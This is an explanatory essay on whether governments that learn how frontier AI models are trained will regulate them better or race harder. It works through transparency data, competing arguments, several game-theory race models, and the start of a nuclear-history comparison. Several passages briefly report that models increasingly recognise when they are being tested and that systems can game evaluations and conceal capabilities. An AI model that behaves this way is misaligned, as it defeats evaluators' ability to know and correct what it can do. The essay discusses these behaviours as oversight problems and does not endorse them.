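# Government understanding of AI model training: better regulation or a faster arms race?

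## What governments can learn about model training, and the two predictions about what follows

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, train these models and know far more about the process than the officials who might regulate them, a gap economists call an information asymmetry. Many people who work on AI policy want governments to narrow it by hiring technical staff, testing models and making companies report on their training, and they expect this to improve regulation. Others expect something closer to an arms race, in which officials who understand what training can produce fund more of it, keep it secret and hurry to stay ahead of other states.

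Both predictions concern how officials act on what they know about AI training. That knowledge includes the number of chips in a data centre and a finding that a model can help someone culture a pathogen, and there is no reason to expect these to affect a minister in the same way.

### How developers train a frontier model

Developers first gather an immense number of examples from across the internet, then remove duplicates and harmful material, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts. They also license text from publishers, reuse what their customers type, pay contractors to write new examples and generate synthetic data with other AI models.

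Pre-training, the first training run, comes next. The model is a network of simple processing units, and each connection has a numerical strength, called its weight. For a language model, the training software hides the next fragment of a text, has the model predict it, measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly so that the error would have been smaller. It repeats this across billions or trillions of examples, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but is still unrefined.

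The usual measure of a training run's size is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. A rough estimate requires only the number of chips, the speed of each chip, the share of that speed the developer achieves, and the length of the run. A hundred thousand chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and working at 40 per cent of that for 90 days, perform about 3 × 10^26 operations. An outsider who learns the chip count and the dates can therefore estimate the compute without seeing any code.

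Post-training then shapes the base model's behaviour and adds skills. Developers train the model further on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that human raters prefer or, in mathematics and programming, outputs that pass an automatic check. They may also use distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one and can work with as few as 1,000 examples. By the start of 2026, a growing share of the improvement in models came from post-training and from extra computation when models are used, so a regulator who watched only the first training run would miss much of what makes a model capable.

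Between rounds of post-training, developers run evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do and how it behaves. These tests do not reliably predict what a model will do in real use, and models have become better at recognizing when they are being tested.

A finished model is easy to copy and hard to trace. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that training may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few can run the result. The weights of the largest openly available models come to about a terabyte. This is a large part of why people who want oversight care so much about training, the last stage at which the operation is big enough to find.

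Much of this process is secret. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 items of public disclosure. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute and how people use the finished models. The average fell partly because the index changed its questions and added some very secretive companies. But some companies also withdrew facts they had once published. For example, AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed the compute for its model in 2024 (6 × 10^23 operations) but not in 2025.

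The index measures what the public can see, and a government with a testing agreement or legal powers may see more. Even so, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says policymakers have limited knowledge of how most advanced models are developed, especially models that companies use internally and have not released. The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that independent experts would need to know which data and training methods the developer used, whether those methods are known to produce addiction or dependency in users, and what safeguards and monitoring surround the deployed system (openparliament.ca). He added that the companies had published most of their research about five years earlier but no longer do.

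### Hazards, inputs and rivals

A government can learn what can go wrong with a model, what makes models stronger, or how far other developers and states have got. Each kind of knowledge is useful for both regulation and competition.

| What officials learn about | Example | Use in oversight | Use in a race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards | A model can find and exploit flaws in widely used software | Require safeguards before release | Turn the ability into a weapon |
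| Inputs | The chips, data and post-training methods behind a jump in ability | Choose which training runs to inspect | Pay for the same ingredients at home and deny them to others |
| Rivals' progress | How close another country's developers are to the frontier | Judge whether restraint is safe | Justify haste |

The distinction matters in practice because officials can sometimes acquire one kind without another. For example, a testing body can establish that a model gives dangerous help with a pathogen without learning how the developer trained it. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) proposes a similar way to sort the information that the British and American government AI institutes hold, based on whether it is proprietary or sensitive and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or raise security risks. The two institutes would share low-risk information by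 default with an international network of such institutes, and the most sensitive information with a few trusted allies at most.

The sorting is less clear inside a ministry, though, because officials can read the same example differently. One can take the software example in the table as a warning, while another sees a reason to pursue the technology.

Knowledge of inputs also becomes outdated quickly. Barnett collects estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold to sixtyfold each year. Even if chips did not improve, a training run that uses 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years at the low estimate and fewer than 30 at the high one. The range is so wide that an official who learned the facts of training well today might not know within two years whether they were still true.

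### The oversight argument

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone (then at Cambridge University) and Jack Clark (then at the AI company Anthropic) argued for government expertise in AI before most governments had any. They wanted governments to measure AI systems continuously, largely with their own staff, instead of convening experts whenever something surprised them.

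They reason that staff who measure AI systems narrow the information gap between government and AI companies. Legislators who know what the systems do can then aim rules at the features that cause harm, and inspectors with the right tests can notice when a company breaks those rules. Inspectors have to keep testing because developers keep updating their products. A government with its own measurements also depends less on what companies say about themselves. Whittlestone and Clark warned that industry can end up assessing itself if officials leave others to set the standards.

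Facial recognition gives the chain some support. In 2018 the academic project Gender Shades found that commercial systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types, and IBM changed its product in response. The next year the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested more than a hundred such systems and found significant disparities between demographic groups. This is evidence that outsiders, including a government agency working at scale, can find faults through testing and get some of them fixed. But this was an easy case, because the testers needed only the product and a set of photographs. Nobody can confidently work out from a finished language model what data went into it or what its reinforcement learning rewarded.

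Whittlestone and Clark assumed that governments would work from commercially available products and published research, which was plentiful in 2021, and did not ask for access to company secrets. If Krueger is right that the companies have largely stopped publishing, much of the information their proposal relied on is no longer being released, and a government that wants to understand training now needs either legal powers or the companies' cooperation.

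Access to information about AI models does little for regulators who lack the skill to evaluate it. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) gives the example of Basel II, the international capital rules for banks, under which large banks disclosed their internal risk models. Regulators could not judge whether the models did what the banks claimed, and the problem became clear only in the 2008 financial crisis. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) raises a harder objection. It separates the expertise needed to talk credibly with developers from the expertise needed to build the systems. AI regulators rely on the first kind, which the paper argues is no longer enough once systems can game evaluations and conceal their capabilities. Developers face much the same problem with their own models, so a regulator who knew everything the company knew might still not know enough.

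Even so, governments are not better off ignorant. Barnett, whose employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants frontier development halted, argues that governments may discover a dangerous threshold only after a developer has crossed it, and that without visibility a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew it existed. Winter and Bullock are more optimistic and expect the benefits of advanced AI to outweigh its risks, but they make a similar recommendation in *Radical Optionality*. They want governments to build expertise and information-gathering powers now, because this capacity takes years to develop, and to regulate later if the need becomes clear. By their account, taxpayers would pay for this capacity and it would hardly hinder innovation, but that holds only if governments use it for regulation.

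### The race argument

In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, named two ways of thinking about advanced AI. In the competition frame, the main question is which country or company will build the most powerful systems first and so make the decisions that follow. In the caution frame, the main question is whether AI endangers everyone at once, in which case a furious race should be avoided. In a 2023 post on what governments could do, Karnofsky saw some merit in both frames but thought governments were far too inclined towards competition, and he was nervous about most of the ways they might get involved.

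That inclination drives the race argument. An official learns how developers train models and what the models can do. Already thinking in terms of national advantage, the official is struck most by the technology's potential to shift the balance of power. The government then spends money on development and keeps the results secret to protect them. Other states notice the spending and the secrecy, infer that the stakes are high, and respond in kind. None of this requires anyone to be stupid or malicious, because an official could accept every warning about danger and still decide that the safest course is to build the technology first, carefully.

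The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an attention hazard as the risk that comes from merely drawing attention to a powerful idea, even one that people already know. Bostrom was thinking of adversaries, who must search through a vast number of possible ways to do harm. A country that publicly worries about engineered viruses narrows that search for them. Applying the concept to one's own government extends it, since the government isn't looking for ways to do harm. The worry there is that officials will remember that the technology is powerful but forget that it is dangerous.

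Bostrom also described how military research can hurt the country that leads in it. This could happen if secrets leak faster as the technological gap widens, so that no country can stay more than about one generation of weapons ahead. Developing new weapons sooner would then not extend the lead, but it would give both sides more destructive weapons sooner. In Bostrom's example, a state with overwhelming conventional superiority might be unwise to rush to develop a fission bomb that its enemies were nowhere near building.

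The essay describes mechanisms but does not estimate how often they operate, and Bostrom expressly set aside how common or serious such harms are. It also does not recommend silence, since clumsy attempts to suppress an idea tend to draw attention to it.

The oversight literature itself offers some support for the race argument. Alongside safety testing, Whittlestone and Clark list comparing countries' AI strength, finding areas of research in which a country should keep its lead, and directing research money accordingly. They write that monitoring compute could help a government "identify and develop strategic AI capabilities". The proposal is open about these uses, which may have been sensible if the aim was to interest a treasury. But the same staff would use the same data for both purposes, and the proposal doesn't settle which would take priority.

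The argument has weak points too. Drawing officials' attention to AI is only hazardous if they would otherwise have focused on something else, and in a year when AI companies dominate the business pages and lobby in every capital, a technical briefing can't add much to the impression that AI matters. It does add detail, which may reduce officials' enthusiasm. If they learn that developers cannot reliably control their own models, they learn that the technology is less usable than it looked. Information about rivals can remove a reason to hurry if a competitor turns out to be far behind, or supply one if the competitor is close. Game theorists have formal results on when such information slows or intensifies a race.

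Although Karnofsky feared a race, he still recommended that governments hire and educate people who take the largest risks seriously and can balance the two frames. His main concrete suggestion was better intelligence on AI capabilities in other countries, partly to prevent premature and paranoid racing. He advised against ramping up research that makes AI more capable. So a person can fear a race without wanting governments to stay ignorant. The more natural concern is who in government learns what, since a safety regulator that knows about hazards seems likely to behave quite differently from a defence ministry that knows about inputs.

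### National leadership and regulatory capture

Some people would welcome the outcome that proponents of the race argument fear. Winter and Bullock cite Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essays *Situational Awareness*, which call for an eventual American government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work), modeled on the Manhattan Project and with private companies barred from the field. They also cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has proposed an "entente" strategy for democracies. In the competition frame, the first country to build AGI will decide how the world uses it, so that country should be a decent one, and it needs state money to get there first. On this view, a government that studies training and decides to spend has understood the situation correctly.

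This disagreement is partly about values, which evidence won't settle. The factual questions are whether the leader can control what it builds, whether a lead lasts once secrets leak, and whether rivals would have raced anyway. State control could arguably reduce danger by leaving fewer developers. The United States and the Soviet Union competed in nuclear weapons while cooperating to keep them from spreading. But state control would also concentrate great power in whichever governments held the technology.

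A different worry is regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that agencies lack the expertise to regulate new technologies, so they turn to industry experts for guidance. The largest companies, which have the most at stake and are the best organised, then end up shaping rules that keep out smaller competitors. Dickinson draws on the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit. He also draws on Friedrich Hayek to argue that no agency could gather all the knowledge that detailed rules would require, because it is scattered, local and constantly changing. Dickinson would leave most regulation to courts and to general law on fraud, injury and contract.

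Whittlestone and Clark start from the same danger and conclude that governments need experts of their own. The disagreement depends largely on whether governments can hire them. Krueger told the Canadian committee that the companies have far more talent because they pay much higher salaries, and that the imbalance would take a long time to correct. If so, many government experts will be on loan from industry or hoping to work there. Dickinson's alternative also has a weakness, because courts mostly act after an injury, and some of the harms that worry Barnett could not be undone.

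Regulatory capture also complicates the choice between regulation and a race, because experts borrowed from industry can pass its views on to officials. Barnett expects company leaders, who rose by believing in the value of advanced AI, to lobby against restraint. Officials who learn about training mainly from such people may learn about AI's strategic value before its hazards.

### Evidence for each prediction, and the shared-cause problem

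If the oversight prediction is right, what regulators learn should visibly affect what they do. Officials might discover a technical fact and then change a rule in a way that the fact explains. An agency might catch a violation through its own tests, or overrule a company on a technical question and turn out to be correct. Whittlestone and Clark also predicted what would happen without monitoring: companies would deploy harmful systems that governments lacked the tools to address, surprised legislators would pass hurried and imprecise laws, and industry would pay for measurement schemes that suited its own interests. These predictions are useful but loosely worded. Hurried laws, for example, are common on most subjects, so passing one on AI would be weak evidence. Comparing well-informed governments with poorly informed ones would be a better test. If both wrote much the same rules, that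 would count against the oversight prediction.

Good evidence for the race prediction would be a budget, secrecy order or trade restriction that cited something officials had learned about model training and that led a rival to respond. Spending that began before anyone in government understood the technology would count against the prediction. So would a government that raced while knowing almost nothing about the technology, because that would suggest that fear of the other side is enough to start a race.

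If governments learn more about model training just as the arms race speeds up, the timing alone is weak evidence that one caused the other. Governments learn most about a technology when it is advancing fastest. After a leap in capability, officials question the companies, rivals look more threatening, and funding increases. Learning and racing would then rise together even if neither affected the other.

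Comparing years when a government studied training closely with years when it did not can be misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose AI capabilities leap in half of all years. In those years, there is an 80 per cent chance that the government studies training closely and, independently, an 80 per cent chance that it steps up the race. In other years, both chances are 20 per cent. Learning has no influence on racing in this example, yet an observer would find the government stepping up the race in 68 per cent of the years when it learned and 32 per cent of the years when it did not. If leaps also prompted new laws, the same comparison would appear to support the prediction that learning leads to better oversight.

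Causation can also run from policy to knowledge. A government that has already decided to race will hire experts and gather intelligence to race better, and its new knowledge will then look like the cause of that decision.

A government that built up its expertise during a lull, as Winter and Bullock recommend, would give a cleaner test. But lulls have been scarce, and if Barnett is right that there are thresholds nobody can see in advance, officials would probably have trouble recognising a lull. More promising evidence would come from records of who knew what and when, from officials in the same government who faced the same events with different knowledge, and from cases where officials learned something partly by accident, through a letter or a leak that might easily have arrived a year later.

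## What game theory says about information and racing

Economists and political scientists have modelled races to build a dangerous technology, sometimes comparing racers who know each other's strength with racers who do not. In an early result that supports the race prediction, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found in *Racing to the Precipice* that disaster generally becomes more likely as teams racing to build AI learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. Later work has narrowed that finding considerably, and models of other kinds of information sometimes give the opposite result.

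The predicted outcome in all of these models is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own. The models therefore assume that players calculate well and expect everyone else to do the same, which overestimates most ministries.

### A race in which ignorance is safest

Armstrong and colleagues imagine n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

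A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Dropping all precautions adds only one point to a team's score, so the race is decided mostly by capability when µ is large and mostly by dropping precautions when µ is small.

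Suppose no team knows any capability, not even its own. The teams are then in identical positions, so they all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se, so the extra chance is worth εse/µ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing. That costs ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

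se/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en).

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

With private information, each team knows only its own capability x. Strong teams can choose more safety because they will probably win anyway. The same balance of gains and losses gives a safety level of s = x/k, up to a maximum of 1, where k = en − e + 1. The most capable team always wins. Averaging over its possible capabilities gives a risk of 1 − nµ/((n + 1)k) if µ is below k, and k^n/((n + 1)µ^n) otherwise.

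With public information, every team knows every capability, and the outcome depends on the gap Δ between the top two. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. That would earn it slightly less than s − Δ, whereas letting the leader win earns it s(1 − e). The runner-up holds back as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is larger than e. For µ of at least e, the risk is (µ − e)^(n+1)/(e(n + 1)µ^n) − µ/(e(n + 1)) + 1.

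With two teams, these formulas give the following risks of disaster:

| Enmity and capability range | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 1, µ = 10 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

For example, if e = 1 and µ = 2, en is 2, so ignorant teams choose complete safety. With private information, k is also 2, and the risk is 4/(3 × 4), or 1/3. With public information, the risk is 1/12 − 2/3 + 1, or 5/12.

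Ignorance is safest in every row, but whether private or public information is riskier varies. Under private information, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team wins only if the others are weak too, which is rare when skill matters a lot. Under public information, the leader cuts corners whenever the runner-up is close behind, however strong the two teams are. This is why the public risk is about seven times the private risk at µ = 10. When enmity and µ are both low, nearly every team counts as weak and cuts corners if it cannot see the others, while a leader who can see a comfortable gap takes a little more care. At e = 0.5, the two risks are equal when µ is 5/3, and public information is more dangerous above that.

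Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread does harm. They suggest that teams share more when enmity and the importance of capability are both low, and keep their knowledge secret when either is high. They add that secrecy can make trust harder to build.

A government that studies how its own companies train models is moving from no information towards private information, and in this model that step never lowers the risk. In 2013, *Racing to the Precipice* described the no-information case as close to reality, because researchers knew their own resources but not how hard AI was to build. That description fits the companies of 2026 much less well. The practical comparison now is between private and public information. Which is riskier depends on e and µ, and nobody has measured either.

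Other factors in the model can have larger effects than information. At e = 1 and µ = 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk under complete ignorance from 0 to 60 per cent. Enmity (e) matters as much, and a briefing on AI may do most of its damage by raising it. With µ = 1, two ignorant teams choose complete safety at e = 0.5, but at e = 1 they choose s = 0.5 and the risk is 50 per cent. A briefing that convinces an official that losing the race would be twice as bad as previously thought doubles e, even if the official learns nothing about anyone's capabilities.

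### The payoff cliff, and what luck does to it

In the 2013 model, a team that is even slightly ahead is certain to win. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a 2018 blog post, traces the race to the bottom to this feature. When two teams are almost level, the one behind can turn certain defeat into certain victory with an infinitesimal cut in safety, so it will make the cut.

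A team is less tempted to move resources from safety to capabilities if a little more effort on capabilities raises its chance of winning only a little. In the post's model, the team should make the shift only when the relative fall in its chance of building safe AI, divided by the relative rise in its chance of winning, is less than the relative value it would lose if its rival won instead. Suppose a shift lowers the chance of safety from 80 to 76 per cent, a relative fall of 5 per cent, and raises the chance of winning from 50 to 55 per cent, a relative rise of 10 per cent. The ratio is one half, so the shift is worthwhile, roughly, only if a rival's victory would lose the team more than half the value it expects from its own.

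That loss depends partly on how careful the rival is. If a team values its rival's safe AI at 80 per cent of its own, and the rival is 25 per cent more likely to build AI safely, the team loses nothing by coming second (0.8 × 1.25 = 1) and has no reason to cut corners. So learning about a rival's precautions can make a race less intense even where learning about its capabilities would not. Armstrong and colleagues leave out learning about precautions because the teams in their model can work out everyone's safety level from the equilibrium.

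The cliff also helps explain why ignorance looks so good in their model. A team that does not know where its rivals stand cannot tell where the edge is, so its uncertainty smooths the payoff much as luck would. If real races already involve plenty of luck, ignorance smooths the payoff less.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, put the luck in. Two states choose safety levels as before, but a state with score k₁ now beats a state with score k₂ with probability

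1/(1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂))).

The parameter m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0 the outcome is a coin toss, and as m grows without limit the model approaches the 2013 model. If two states are evenly matched and only one cuts its safety by 0.1, that state's chance of winning rises from 50 per cent to 52.5 per cent when m = 1, to 65 per cent when m = 6, and to 99 per cent when m = 50.

Knowing the other side's capability now has two opposing effects. States compete less if they find they are far apart, but cut corners to get ahead if they find they are close. If m is high, the danger from close races outweighs the other effect, because a small sacrifice of safety nearly decides the race. If m is low, the same sacrifice gains little, so even states that are level quickly become careful. States that know only their own capability adjust more slowly. They never learn that they are far apart,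 so a weak state keeps cutting corners, and luck gives it a better chance of winning.

Public information is therefore riskier than private information only when the race is highly decisive. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public information becomes riskier at m = 6. At that level, a state that drops all its precautions beats an equal but fully careful rival 99.8 per cent of the time. Even above that point, public information need not add much risk. With the same settings, the 2013 formulas, which leave no room for luck, give a risk of about 49 per cent under both private and public information.

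So the objection about the cliff explains much of the 2013 result, but not all. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that states ignorant of their own capability are always at least as safe as states that know it, however much the outcome depends on luck. They also let the losing state cause some of the danger, for example through its own tests, and find that this makes the race riskier whatever the states know.

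Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s as their historical example of dangerous ignorance. By 1957 the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The United States rushed to catch up, then learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had 4 such missiles to its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the build-up. But the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965 and built most of them after it learned the truth, so ignorance may explain why the build-up began but not why it continued.

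The paper's example of the opposite effect is the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957. The launch showed the Americans that a rival they had underestimated was level or ahead, and President Eisenhower, who had not treated speed as a priority, sped up the American satellite programme. Both cases were chosen to illustrate the model, so neither is a strong test of it.

### Whether understanding training makes the race more decisive

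If the harm from public information depends on m, it matters whether learning how training works would make officials see the race as more decisive. There is a fair case that it would. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be high when a technology builds on an existing one and everyone can see how effort turns into progress, and low when researchers are still searching widely for something that works. They think the race for the atomic bomb became more decisive as estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed narrowed.

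Developers have found that a language model's prediction errors fall in a fairly regular way as training compute rises. An official who learns this, and little else, may conclude that the country with the most chips will win. To that official, even a small lead would look decisive, and using chips for safety work would seem to risk falling behind.

Learning more about how models are trained might undo some of that. An official who also knows about post-training, distillation and the rapid fall in the compute needed for a given ability has reason to doubt that a lead in chips decides the race. Partial knowledge seems more dangerous here than either ignorance or expertise, but this is a guess about how officials think, not a result of the model.

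The model also assumes that both states know the true m, but a briefing changes only what one side believes. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that a state may cut corners if it thinks its rival sees the race as decisive, even if it doesn't see the race that way itself, because it expects the rival to cut corners. They also warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress can add to the danger. A government could therefore make a race more dangerous by sounding certain in public, whatever its own experts had concluded.

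### What learning about hazards changes

Every player in the two models above already knows exactly how much risk each level of safety carries, so the models can't represent a government discovering that AI is harder to control than it had thought. Models that vary how harmful a disaster would be come closer to addressing what effect a warning has.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that each choose between racing towards superintelligence and pausing. They define superintelligence as AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant work. They assume that a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, while a state that pauses runs no such risk but is more likely to lose. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe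 inflicts a loss of C on both states, and C may be far greater than 1.

The model also has an uncertainty parameter σ, which works like 1/m. If the rival pauses, a state should pause too when C is at least

(W/0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15/σ)) × q − 1,

where q is the probability that the rival would win if both made the same choice. If the rival races, the condition for pausing is that C is at least

(0.85W/0.15) × (exp(0.15/σ) − 1) × q − 1.

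For two equal states (q = 0.5) with everything at stake (W = 1), the thresholds are:

| Uncertainty σ | Cost C at which a state pauses if its rival pauses | Cost C at which it pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |

Both states race below the lower figure in a row and pause above the higher one. Between the two figures, each state wants to match the other, and the outcome depends on trust.

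A warning that raises the perceived harm of losing control therefore favours a pause. Greater certainty that superintelligence can be built strongly favours a race. A state that puts C at 1.2 would join a pause when σ is 0.2 but race when σ is 0.1. This complicates briefing a minister, because the same demonstration of a powerful model can raise both the fear of losing control and confidence that someone will build superintelligence. Which effect is larger depends on the demonstration and probably on the minister.

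Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their equations one of the two states always wins, so σ measures luck. They also assume that C is fixed and the same for both states, and leave different beliefs about it to later work. To show that perceived risk is rising, they cite expert statements, opinion polls and the founding of government safety institutes. These are evidence of concern, but they don't show that concern has outgrown the desire to win. Two of the paper's authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

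A model from the research organisation RAND gives less reason for hope about what a warning can do by itself. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The first to reach AGI gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance x, below one half, of being first. If either country accelerates, both payoffs fall by c.

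If its rival keeps to the baseline, a country that accelerates gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If x is 0.3 and A is 10 more than B, the gain is 2. When c is below 2, both countries accelerate even though both would prefer that neither did, which is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is above 2, it is also stable for both to keep to the baseline. Mutual acceleration remains stable however large c is, because a country whose rival accelerates suffers the loss either way and can improve its chance of winning by accelerating too.

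Knowing about the hazard is thus not enough in this model. Each country must also believe that the other knows about it and will act on it. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and draw the same conclusions from it. They list differing perceptions and incomplete information among the model's limitations.

RAND's model differs from that of Roussel and colleagues in whether one side's caution still helps when the other side races. In Roussel's model it does, because a careful state may win and then nothing goes wrong, whereas in RAND's the damage is done as soon as anyone accelerates. Roussel's assumption seems more natural for a danger such as the winner losing control of its AI, and RAND's for dangers that spread from any developer, such as stolen models or help with weapons.

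Companies can be stuck in the same way. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) found that firms race when there are enough of them in the market, even though reaching AGI has negative expected value. Dziuda explains in an article from their university (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. A regulator who showed such firms better evidence of danger would be telling them something they had already taken into account.

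### Hidden progress and mutual restraint

In the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, players see each other's capabilities and then choose once, so they can't respond to what a rival does next. Information looks more useful when a race unfolds over time, because a player can slow down on condition that others do and speed up again if they cheat.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can each develop AI at any speed from 0 to 1. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, below 1. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. The firms can race at speed 1 or pace, which means advancing together at speed g.

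A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. Suppose, for simplicity, that disaster arrives at a constant rate λ whenever capability is above the line. If both firms race, their profits grow faster than under pacing by (1 − g)(α − β). If λ is less than that, the extra growth outweighs the danger and no agreement to pace can last. If only one firm races, its profits grow faster by (1 − g)α. If λ is at least that large, a firm gains nothing by racing, even undetected, so pacing can last without monitoring.

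Between those two values, whether pacing survives depends on what the firms can see. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a new model stays hidden inside the company for a time L before deployment. A firm that breaks the agreement can race unseen for that long and build a lead of L(1 − g). If g is one half and the delay is six months, the lead equals three months of full-speed progress. Pacing survives only if L is below a certain limit.

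With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, the two cutoffs for λ are 0.5 and 1. Under the paper's condition, the longest tolerable delay is about 0.09 units of time when λ is 0.6 and about 0.35 when λ is 0.8. This somewhat greater danger lets the agreement survive roughly four times as much secrecy. Only the ratio matters, because the units are arbitrary.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, perhaps through outside evaluators who work inside the company. This is close to the opposite of Armstrong's advice to keep knowledge private when enmity is high. The advice differs because firms in the newer model can respond to a breach, and the threat of a response deters breaches. Openness makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it, because racing by both firms is an equilibrium at every delay in the version with hidden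 models.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, is less reassuring. It models firms that can stop developing but cannot start again, and that suspect their rival may be a kind that never stops. When trust is low, both firms race until disaster strikes. When trust is middling, stopping at once and racing until disaster can both be equilibria. Faster monitoring can at first make things worse in this case, because a firm that will soon find out whether its rival has stopped loses little by waiting to see, and if both firms wait, neither stops. Stopping first becomes safe again only when detection is faster still.

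An incomplete system for monitoring rivals could therefore do harm that a better one would undo. But this result assumes that stopping is irreversible, and a real company or state that paused could usually resume. Fudenberg and Koh wrote both papers about firms, but they think the results may also apply to competition between the United States and China.

### A regulator in the race

None of these models includes a regulator who gains information. RAND's model assumes that governments direct their companies' choices, Emery-Xu and Roussel treat states as single players, and the models of firms either leave government out of the race or include it only through policy. The oversight prediction is about an official who finds out what a company is doing and makes it stop. The models that vary information about capabilities cannot test that prediction, because every player in them freely chooses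 its own level of safety.

Adding a safety rule to the 2013 model shows how a well-informed regulator could increase the risk of disaster. In a race between two countries with public information, enmity of 0.5 and a gap of 0.3, the leader chooses safety of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 if there is no rule, and the risk of disaster is 40 per cent. If the leader's regulator learns enough about training to enforce safety of 0.8, the rival can win with safety just under 0.5. Winning this way is worth more to the rival than the 0.4 it would get by losing, so it overtakes the leader, and the risk of disaster rises to about 50 per cent.

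A stricter rule would have worked better. If the regulator enforced complete safety, the rival would win with safety just under 0.7 and the risk would be about 30 per cent. But the leader's payoff would fall from 0.6 to 0.35, and a government that cared mainly about its own position would not allow the rule. If both countries enforced safety of 0.8, the risk would be 20 per cent and both would be better off than with no rule. The leader's payoff would rise from 0.6 to 0.8 and the rival's from 0.3 to 0.4.

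The particular numbers should not be given much weight. In a plain-language summary of their paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager caution readers against relying heavily on any one model, including theirs. Still, the example shows why a regulator's knowledge can help at home but not abroad. The rival would prefer to cheat on the joint rule, since winning with safety of just under 0.5 is worth more to it than 0.4. The agreement would therefore last only if the leader could detect the cheating in time to respond.

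## Nuclear weapons: what governments did with scientists' knowledge, 1939 to 1963

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that uranium nuclei split when neutrons strike them. Over the next 25 years scientists kept explaining new facts about nuclear weapons to their governments. People who fear an AI arms race point to what followed, citing the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the American missile build-up that began in the late 1950s. Those who want informed regulation of AI can point to a 1946 plan for international control and the 1963 test ban treaty.

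### From Einstein's letter to the Manhattan Project

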